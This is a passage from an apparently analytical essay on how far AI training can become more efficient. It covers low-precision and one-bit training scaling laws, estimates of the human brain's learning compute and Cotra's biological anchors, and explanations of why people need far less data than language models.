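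The largest published case is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion on each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit multiplications, but kept the last 16 layers and several other sensitive parts at higher precision. To measure the effect, the team copied the model after 5 trillion and 10 trillion tokens and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was about 0.3 per cent higher than the copies'. A third copy, taken after 16 trillion tokens, ended with almost the same loss as the 4-bit model, but training was by then becoming unstable at both precisions.

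For a model of Chinchilla's size, Kumar's law with γ = 4 implies a loss about 2.3 per cent higher at 4 bits than at 16. The observed penalty is several times smaller, probably because block scales and selective use of higher precision work better than the plain rounding used in 2024. The true penalty may be larger than observed, because Nvidia didn't train a full 16-bit version for comparison, and the copies that switched to 16 bits late in training may not have fully recovered from the earlier 4-bit training.

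A 0.3 per cent gap in loss still matters. For Chinchilla it would be about 0.006 nats, and the model's loss is only 0.16 nats above the floor. By the corrected scaling law, removing 0.006 nats takes about 23 per cent more compute. That would cancel the gain in the run described in *Dory1.0-4B*, where 4-bit arithmetic made training about 20 per cent faster overall. That run switched to 16 bits for its last quarter, which recovers much of the lost accuracy but gives up the speedup for that part.

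### An error that training cannot remove

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some rounding error persists at any model size. A larger model could always compensate if rounding only reduced the effective number of parameters. They illustrate the persistent error with a single weight whose ideal value is 1/4 but which must be rounded to 0 or 1, where the loss is the squared distance from 1/4.

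When the rounded weight is 0, each correction pushes the precise copy up, until it passes 1/2 and the rounded weight jumps to 1. The next correction is three times as large and pushes the copy back down. The rounded weight is therefore 1 a quarter of the time, and the average loss is 3/16. Staying at 0 would give a loss of 1/16, but further training never lowers the average to that.

Kim, Saha and colleagues added such a constant error to the scaling law and fitted the new law to 375 training runs with models of 280 to 910 million parameters. The new law predicted the loss of larger models and longer runs better than an earlier law without the constant. Even the best 4-bit method they tested raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model by about 1.1 per cent. Rounding in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, did more damage than rounding in the backward pass, which computes the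 corrections.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best precision doesn't depend on the compute budget if developers can also choose the model's size. In the new law, the best precision rises with the budget because the constant error doesn't shrink with the other parts of the loss. If 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic run 3 and 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at about 10^20 FLOP and the backward pass at about 5 × 10^22. Both thresholds are below the 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

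The second threshold is about 250 times beyond the largest run in the fit, and Nvidia's results are evidence against it. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training was under 1 per cent for a small model, under 0.6 per cent for a larger one and about 0.3 per cent for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Most of the penalty at small scale therefore seems to shrink as models grow, though a constant error of up to 0.3 per cent would still fit the data. Making up for such an error would take more compute as models improve. For a model half as far above the floor as Chinchilla, making up the same 0.006 nats would take about 50 per cent more compute.

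### Three-valued and one-bit weights

Ma and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks with three-valued weights could perform as well as ordinary ones, which seems to contradict Kumar's results. Kumar and colleagues point out that such networks round only the weights, which tolerate rounding better than activations do, and that their designers adapted the architecture and training schedule to three-valued weights.

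Maskey and colleagues fitted a scaling law for weight rounding alone. By their fit, a three-valued weight is worth about 0.39 of a full-precision one, so a three-valued network needs roughly 2.5 times as many parameters but still uses much less memory. They also got lower losses when they matched the permitted values to the distribution of the weights instead of spacing them evenly. With values chosen this way, a model with 1-bit weights (1.25 bits including the scales) has about four times as many effective parameters per gigabyte as a 16-bit model.

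They tested this with three models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of weights and trained on 150 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each scored 33 per cent, the one with 12 billion at 4 bits scored 51, and the one with 31 billion at 1 bit scored 52. The 1-bit model was also the best of the three at writing code, but the 4-bit model did better on school mathematics.

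The comparison holds memory fixed but lets compute vary. Because quantisation-aware training multiplies at high precision, the 31-billion-parameter model took nearly eight times as much training compute as the smallest one. With that much compute, the 4-billion-parameter model could have read over a trillion tokens. One-bit weights are therefore a good way to fit a capable model into a small memory, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce the compute needed to train it.

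### How far a full model can shrink

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. If the model were full, with each parameter holding the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, it would contain 450 gigabytes of information. Shrinking the 16-bit version by more than a factor of about 4.4 would then lose some of that information. Moonshot distributes the model with 4-bit weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes, so there would be very little room to shrink it further.

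The limit of 4.4 depends on the estimate that each parameter holds 3.6 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter found for invented biographies, the model's contents would take up 250 gigabytes and the limit would be 8. A model that isn't full can shrink further. But Morris and colleagues treat 3.6 bits as a lower bound on capacity, and if parameters can hold more, a full model can't shrink as much.

It is difficult to get near the limit by simple rounding. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li filled to about 2 bits per parameter lost nothing when rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, even though 4 bits is twice what the contents required. The facts were evidently spread over more than the leading digits of each weight. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and a model trained at 4 bits from the start might keep more.

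### The least number of bits for a given error

A developer may be willing to lose a little accuracy for a smaller model. Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which he set out fully in 1959, gives the smallest number of bits per value that any code needs to stay within a permitted error. For independent values from a bell curve with variance σ², and a permitted mean squared error of d, it is

½ log2(σ²/d)

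Each extra bit therefore divides the smallest possible squared error by four.

Rounding isn't far from this limit. Rounding each value to the nearer of two levels uses 1 bit and leaves an error of 0.36σ², which an ideal code could match with 0.73 bits. Rounding to three levels uses 1.58 bits and leaves an error of 0.19σ², which an ideal code could match with 1.20 bits. If weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve, better coding of the same weights would therefore save only about a quarter of the bits.

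This limits how well anyone can copy a particular set of weights, but not how small an equally capable network could be, because a different network might do the same job with weights that are easier to store. A bound on that size has to be based on the error in the network's answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of the counting bound for randomly generated facts, in which the minimum number of bits falls as the permitted loss rises, but by no more than the information lost. For their 10 million biographies, allowing an extra bit of loss per person lowers the minimum by 10 million bits, or 2 per cent.

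The proof covers only random facts, but much of real text follows from patterns that a short program might capture. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that behaves like a given model, so repeated failures to compress a model further don't prove that further compression is impossible. Theory about training at low precision is even less developed. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a much simpler kind of learner and describes what is understood about low-precision scaling as mostly empirical.

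### The remaining room in orders of magnitude

The table converts these savings into orders of magnitude, starting from 16 bits.

| Saving | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, for a model holding 3.6 bits per parameter | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Memory, for a model holding 2 bits per parameter | 8 | 0.9 |
| Training cost at Kumar's best precision | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Training time with 4-bit arithmetic in *Dory1.0-4B* | 1.2 | 0.1 |
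| One-bit arithmetic throughout, with no loss of accuracy | 16 | 1.2 |

The last row is a generous upper limit because it assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of bits and that a network of the same size works equally well with one-bit numbers. The counting bound rules out the second assumption for a model that stores 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

These figures are small beside the gains that researchers attribute to algorithms as a whole. The compute needed fell an estimated 22,000-fold (4.3 OOMs) between 2012 and 2023, and Davidson and Houlden expect another 6 to 16 OOMs. At the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimate, the generous cap would equal about a year and a half of progress, and the 20 per cent speed-up about five weeks.

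Even these savings don't count as algorithmic progress by the usual measure, because rounding simplifies each operation without reducing the number of operations. A training run takes the same 6ND FLOP at 4 bits as at 16. The same chip can do more FLOP per second at 4 bits, but only if its designers built in support for the format.

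## The learning compute of the human brain

The usual estimate of the brain's lifetime learning compute is 10^24 FLOP, calculated as 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds, or just under 32 years. People learn to speak, work, raise children and do research in that time, so the figure is the best available evidence of how little compute a general learner needs.

Most of the uncertainty about the brain's total learning compute comes from its rate of computation. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. Leaving out sleep would lower that by about a third, and stopping at age 15 would halve it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, which puts the 30-year total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

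### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses, and releases chemicals there that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse. When the voltage passes a threshold, the next cell fires. Experience changes the strengths of synapses, so these strengths are roughly analogous to the parameters of a language model.

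Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main estimate counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. He assumes that the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Some older estimates assumed 100 spikes a second, which is more than the brain could power. According to a 2003 study of energy use in the cortex, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

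The lowest estimate is one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP, partly to cover a proposal that uses 40 to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The low and high estimates give 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. He allows the same range for computing when each neuron fires.

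The compute for learning has to be estimated separately, and Carlsmith calls it one of his largest uncertainties because nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent activity take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Gradient descent also takes relatively little compute, since by the 6ND rule training a network takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same text. He settles on 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, so learning doesn't move the total out of the range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

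### Is a synaptic event one operation?

The low budget assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse when no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each time step. At 1,000 steps a second, this comes to 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, or 10^26 to 10^27 over 30 years. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, because some new chips skip multiplications by zero. On a chip that can't skip them, the brain's low firing rate doesn't reduce the computation.

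It also assumes that a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tested this by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell from the cortex. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. Imitating 10^11 neurons this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

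Carlsmith treats this result as suggestive but weak. The team thinks a smaller network might be enough, and it set the demanding target of predicting the timing of every spike to the millisecond. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system could usefully perform. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't be used to do that much computing. I find this the most convincing reason to doubt the high figure, though it doesn't prove that the extra complexity is useless.

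### Three checks on the count

A second method starts from a part of the brain whose function scientists understand. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with 10^9 calculations per second. He scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. This scaling is the weak step because it assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina. More recent deep-network models of retinal cells would give higher figures. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the count of spikes.

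The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on its compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which under Landauer's bound allows on the order of 10^22 bit erasures per second at body temperature. At ten erasures per FLOP, which Forethought assumes for computers, that is about 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher than this kind of limit, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

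The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, by AI Impacts, uses a benchmark that counts how many connections in a large network a machine can follow each second. It estimates that the brain follows 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 connections per second, between one and thirty times as many as the best supercomputer of the time. In a small sample of computers, this speed rose in proportion to FLOP per second. If the same ratio held for the brain, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. But engineers choose the ratio in computers, and the brain, which is mostly wiring, may well have a different one.

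These checks are compatible with 10^15 but do little to confirm it.

### Comparison with training runs

Chinchilla's training run in 2022 used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 60 per cent of the lifetime figure. The largest estimate that the research organisation Epoch AI has published for any model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime figure (2.7 OOMs more). The table shows how the ratio depends on how detailed one thinks the model of the neuron needs to be.

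| How a computer represents each neuron | FLOP per second for the brain | Total to age 30 | Grok 4's compute divided by that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum and a threshold, every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| A short formula for spiking, every millisecond | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| Equations for the cell's electrical currents, every tenth of a millisecond | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| A deep network that imitates a detailed cell | 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

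Even if 500 is the right ratio, the brain doesn't necessarily learn 500 times more efficiently, because training efficiency can only be compared at equal performance. Grok 4 answers questions in many languages and on more subjects than any person could study. A 30-year-old can cook, drive, look after a child and learn a new job by doing it. Neither has the other's skills, so the two totals are the compute used to learn different things.

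The brain's total also covers everything it does, including seeing and walking, while a training total leaves out all later use of the model. A training total is not the minimum needed, since a better algorithm might have produced the same model with much less compute. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, which may have used more compute.

Davidson and Houlden compare human learning with a hypothetical AI researcher of equal skill, and put 2 to 6 OOMs between them. Dividing the AI's assumed 10^28 FLOP by Carlsmith's range for the brain gives the same gap. However, the 10^28 FLOP figure is a guess about a system that doesn't exist.

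### What the brain proves

Carlsmith compares his question to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would match the steel, the builder might conclude that 100,000 are enough, but still wouldn't know the smallest number that could work. The brain likewise gives only a lower bound on the maximum efficiency of learning algorithms.

This bound gets weaker the more confident one wants to be. At Carlsmith's best guess, 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce a capable adult. To be at least 90 per cent sure, one would have to assume 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain, which raises the bound to 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so at that level of confidence the brain gives no reason to think current training is inefficient.

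The bound also applies only to learners with a very large memory. One study estimates that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so the brain's 10^14 synapses would store at least about 60 terabytes, over a hundred times the size of the 4-bit version of Kimi K2. A developer who spent 10^24 FLOP and followed Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to data would train a model of about 90 billion parameters, roughly one for every thousand synapses. The brain's example doesn't show that a model this small could learn as well with the same compute.

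The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expects that for some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's capacity. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and nobody has produced a list of such tasks.

### The lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to forecast how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She considered six comparisons, which she called anchors. According to Epoch AI, the idea behind them is to treat the brain as a "proof of concept".

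The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^24 FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, which gives a middle estimate of about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra included this factor because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. One reason was that many models already needed far more data than a person sees. Another was that human-made devices usually use 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts and take 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more energy to manufacture.

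Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. She thought it could be right only if a network ran on 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than the brain and learned from tasks lasting only a few seconds each. The anchor also implied that several companies could have afforded to train transformative AI years earlier. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP by 2019.

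Steven Byrnes disagreed a year later in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's deep networks and that researchers will eventually discover it. Companies can't use the algorithm until then, but afterward training might cost under $10 million.

Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000, saying it counts the inefficiency of machines twice. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second already describes what a computer would need, and the inefficiency appears in the power needed to run it. On the hardware Byrnes had in mind, that is about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

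Byrnes is right about energy, but his argument doesn't address Cotra's point about how much an algorithm learns from each example. He answers that point only by assuming that the new algorithm learns as efficiently as the brain. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone will find such an algorithm, and Byrnes says he doesn't exactly believe his own assumptions.

His boldest claim is that the factor should be well below one. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more computation than doing the sum directly, and a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm can be replaced with one line of code for a sine wave. This is a strong argument against estimates that model each cell in detail. It is weaker against 10^15 FLOP per second, which allows only a few FLOP for each synaptic event. To use much less compute than that, a program would have to skip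 simulating most synaptic events. That is easy for a circuit that only keeps time, but may be impossible for one whose synapses store what a person knows.

Grok 4's estimated compute is within a factor of two of Cotra's middle estimate, and it wasn't transformative in her sense. That supports her doubts about the lifetime anchor for methods like today's, but it has little bearing on Byrnes's claim, which is about an algorithm that nobody has developed.

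### Should the learner pay for evolution?

Human genes build a brain that is ready to learn, so Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. According to a textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent.

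The worms' share, 10^41 FLOP over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds), comes to about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons with about 7,000 connections between them. At Carlsmith's firing rates and one FLOP per spike at each connection, it would perform 700 to 7,000 FLOP per second, which is consistent with that estimate.

Others have tried to bound the total using energy. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gets upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from calories and 6 × 10^40 from the energy that brains use, assuming that other animals turned energy into computation no more efficiently than humans do. Both are below Cotra's estimate, but by at most a factor of five, which is small compared with the 17 OOMs between the evolution and lifetime anchors.

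The larger question is whether evolution's computation should count toward a person's learning at all. If it were divided equally among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, each person's share would be 10^30 FLOP, a million times the lifetime figure, and people would be far less efficient learners than Grok 4. But evolution searches inefficiently. Most of those FLOP went into keeping animals alive, and selection depended only on which of them had offspring. A designer who could measure how well each design learned might find an equally good one with much less computation.

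Counting evolution toward the learning compute of humans would also require counting everything that went into language models toward theirs. That includes their developers' experiments and, more importantly, the text they learn from, which people wrote with brains that the same evolution produced.

I think the right compute figure depends on which limit on efficiency is in question. For a learner that starts with a good design, it is the compute used in a human lifetime. For a process that also has to find the design, it is evolution's 10^41 FLOP. Even that may be too low, because it leaves out the food, predators and weather that anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. We also can't infer from evolution's success on Earth how often such a search would succeed, because we wouldn't be here to ask if it had failed.

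Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens humanity, rejects forecasts of this kind. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, he points out that earlier forecasts from biology were wrong, including Moravec's, which ignored the computation needed for training. If pressed, he would put the right anchor for training between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and a human childhood, in which an efficient learner learns as much as it can from its data.

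The range from 10^24 to 10^41 is wide enough to fit almost any forecast, which supports his view that the anchors can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. The width of the range doesn't weaken the brain's role as a lower bound on the ceiling, because that argument involves no dates and needs only the brain's rate of computation and an agreed starting point.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

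Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a learner could not be much better than the brain. He estimates that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size. He says it is 10 to 100 times wider than it strictly needs to be, but that a smaller one would overheat. It is also a million times slower than a chip, which he explains as a sensible way to run an enormous memory on 10 watts.

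*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's analysis of energy. The outcome matters little for learning algorithms, because thermodynamic limits apply to hardware. Cannell says he doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software.

Two of Cannell's arguments do bear on algorithms. First, he infers that the brain's circuits are close to the shortest possible, because people recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second and each processing step takes about 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 10 to 100 consecutive steps. But the argument concerns the number of consecutive steps, not the total number of operations, and it applies to a brain that has already learned to see. Second, he notes that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because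 the designers of those networks borrowed ideas from the brain.

He accepts that the brain is inefficient at some newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. Someone who takes 100 seconds to do a long multiplication uses about 10^17 FLOP to get a product that a chip computes in one operation. Brains were under no evolutionary pressure to be good at this, or at programming or algebraic geometry. Even if the brain is near-optimal for vision, it may be far from optimal for much of the work that people want AI to do.

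Cannell also argues that any learner can test only a limited number of possible models of the world, so its error should fall as a power of the computation it uses. Deep networks follow such power laws, and he concludes that they and the brain both belong to the best possible class of learners. But two learners that both follow power laws can still need very different amounts of data or computation, because their constants and exponents can differ.

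He also compares the brain directly with DeepMind's AlphaZero. By his count, AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. It considered many more imaginary positions for each real move, so he thinks the brain learns more from each position it imagines. But reaching a similar level after a similar number of games doesn't show that either has reached a limit on learning efficiency.

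Differences between people are evidence against a limit close to the ordinary brain. People's brains perform similar amounts of computation, but some people become far better mathematicians than others with much the same schooling. A defender of Cannell's view could reply that only the most gifted people are near the limit. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence if the best brain evolution has produced so far were also the best possible learner.

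## Why people need less data than language models

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. This is consistent with 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, or about 105,000 hours. He puts the training text of the most capable models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That ratio requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, at the top of his range, while a corpus of 20 trillion is 100,000 times a person's 200 million words. Developers of open models have reported between 15 and 40 trillion, so 100,000 (five orders of magnitude) is a fair round figure.

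The human figure could be lower, since Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million adult words a year, perhaps a third of what Patel's rate implies. Like the comparison of compute totals, the ratio between the human and model figures reflects both how efficiently people and models learn and how much they learn.

### What the genome can hold

Evolution may have done some of the learning before birth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits and the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes. Patel gets 3 gigabytes by counting a full byte per letter. Both figures are far smaller than the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2's 4-bit weights or the roughly 60 terabytes that the brain's synapses may store. The genome is too small to contain a person's trained connections, so Patel concludes that evolution found something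 closer to the settings and goals of a training run. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the goals matter more.

The genome's size is weaker evidence against people inheriting small amounts of knowledge. A language model with 31 million parameters takes up 62 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the genome could hold twelve copies. Evolution couldn't have written English into the genome, but it could have given children a preference for certain kinds of grammar. Noam Chomsky proposed this in 1965, arguing that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same rules.

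Questions are a standard example. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who had seen only simple sentences might move the first one and produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews tests of language models trained on about as many words as a child hears. The models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. This fits Chomsky's view but doesn't prove it, since a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

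Inborn goals could also save a lot of data, and they take few bits to specify. Game-playing programs did badly at games with rare rewards until developers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. With such a reward, the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark, although it needed far more practice than a person does.

The idea that people inherit a superior learning rule has less support. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative proposal for training very large networks, the rules proposed for the brain perform no better than backpropagation, the standard method of computing corrections to a network's weights. The human brain also looks like an enlarged primate brain, with no obvious genetic breakthrough. But nobody knows what rule the brain uses, so the performance of the proposed rules is weak evidence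 against a superior one.

### Counting the senses

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, and by one count sight alone gives them more data than a language model gets from text. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements on guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for 200 million seconds by age 12, so the two eyes send about 2.4 × 10^15 bits in that time, allowing for the overlap between them. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, one-fifteenth as much.

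However, most of what the eyes send is predictable. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Patel estimates that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input by adulthood, at least a thousand times less than the retinal estimate implies. Counting 100 billion tokens of sensory input would shrink the gap from 100,000-fold to a few hundredfold. Sensory input could therefore account for all of the gap or about half of its orders of magnitude, depending on how one counts redundant data.

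People born blind are evidence against the larger counts. Vision supplies most of the sensory bits, yet Patel says that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He makes the same point about deaf people, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for those who grow up among signers, since signing conveys sentences about as fast as speech. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* instead says that blind and deaf people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

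The quantity of sensory data probably doesn't explain why people learn so efficiently, but a small amount of the right data might. A blind child handles objects, moves among them and hears people name them, which may convey most of what matters in relatively few bits. Attempts to give small models similar data have gone badly so far. In a 2024 contest for models trained on about as many words as a child hears, no entry in the text-and-image category beat the organisers' baselines. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the following year's only entry also failed to beat the baselines, possibly because of the ready-made image data that teams had to use.

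### What a player knows before the game starts

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice. But the teenager has already spent 16 years watching objects move. If all 93,000 waking hours in those years count as practice, the ratio falls to about 3,600. The comparison is loose because Tesla doesn't train on every mile, but it shows that the ratio depends heavily on whether earlier experience is counted.

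Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the value of earlier learning directly in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and they gave players no instructions. They then disguised different parts of the game without changing how it worked, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

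| What the team disguised | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects, drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects, drawn misleadingly (enemies as coins, for example) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects, drawn as plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Free space, filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Free space, with every platform and ladder also looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
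| All of these cues together | 20 | 40 |

With every cue hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because many players, presumably the slowest, gave up.

To check whether the disguised versions were harder for any learner, the team trained a program that learns by trial and error on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or where one could walk made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its image network is built on the assumption that they do.

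These cues account for only part of the human advantage. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the objects were disguised, people needed 6,500, so the program still needed about 600 times as many. In the full game, hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold. If it did the same in the simpler game, the program would still need about 100 times as many key presses as people. Even with every cue hidden, people knew that things fall, that arrow keys move the figure and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves found the game extremely hard to finish, even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

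The experiment can't separate inborn knowledge from early learning. The most important piece of knowledge was that distinct objects are worth investigating, and infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months. The second most important was that similar things behave alike, which infants begin to use at three to five months. Quick recognition of particular objects mattered less and develops at 18 to 24 months.

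The same assumptions can also hurt performance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. In another of the team's games, thirty players assumed a princess was the goal, went straight to her, and missed hidden rewards along the way. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

A trained language model has prior knowledge too, and it can often pick up a new notation from a single example, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Patel writes that developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules to add a lasting skill. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another language, so prior learning can't fully explain why people need less data.

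### A larger network

The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and Patel estimates that the largest current models have about 5 × 10^12 parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would reduce the text it needs by a factor of only about four.

That formula describes today's training methods. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that far larger networks, trained on small and varied datasets with large corrections and strong regularisation, would generalise as people do. These networks would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, which would also explain why people forget so much. Nobody has run the proposed test, which is to train models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

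Biology gives mixed support to the idea that people need less data because their brains are large. Among people, brain volume and intelligence are only weakly related, and some children who lose half of their brain early in life develop surprisingly well. Ravens and parrots have much smaller brains than apes but rival them at some tasks. These cases would be hard to explain if size were the main reason.

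### Replay and planning

A learner can also practise in a model of the world built from its own experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns to predict what each action in a game will lead to. Before it moves, it searches through imagined sequences of actions and picks the most promising. It also goes back over old experience with its improved model, so it learns from each real move more than once.

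On a benchmark that allows only two hours of play per game, a learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of games reached a median score 1.29 times the human one. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. It lost mostly in games where rewards are rare or a player has to explore systematically. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. So a learner that starts from nothing can match people's data efficiency when feedback is frequent, but it falls far behind when it has to guess what is worth trying.

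Steven Byrnes doesn't think mental rehearsal explains human efficiency. Someone replaying a chess game in their head isn't paying attention to much else, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. He would also count the imagined games. If a program needed 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he would still consider the 40 million important.

The limited time people spend asleep supports Byrnes's view. Eight hours of sleep could add at most half as much experience as 16 waking hours, unless replay runs faster than real time. By contrast, a program can run imagined games as fast as its chips allow.

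### Does data efficiency require more compute?

Most methods that save data use extra computation, though there are exceptions. EfficientZero V2 runs a search before every move, and ensembles and rewritten text multiply the computation needed for training. If this trade-off always held, a learner as data-efficient as a person might need more training compute than today's largest models, and certainly far more than a home computer can provide. One exception is a method that Lee and colleagues reported in 2026. They first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple random rules, which made later training on text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. This saves both data and compute, though only by a small factor.

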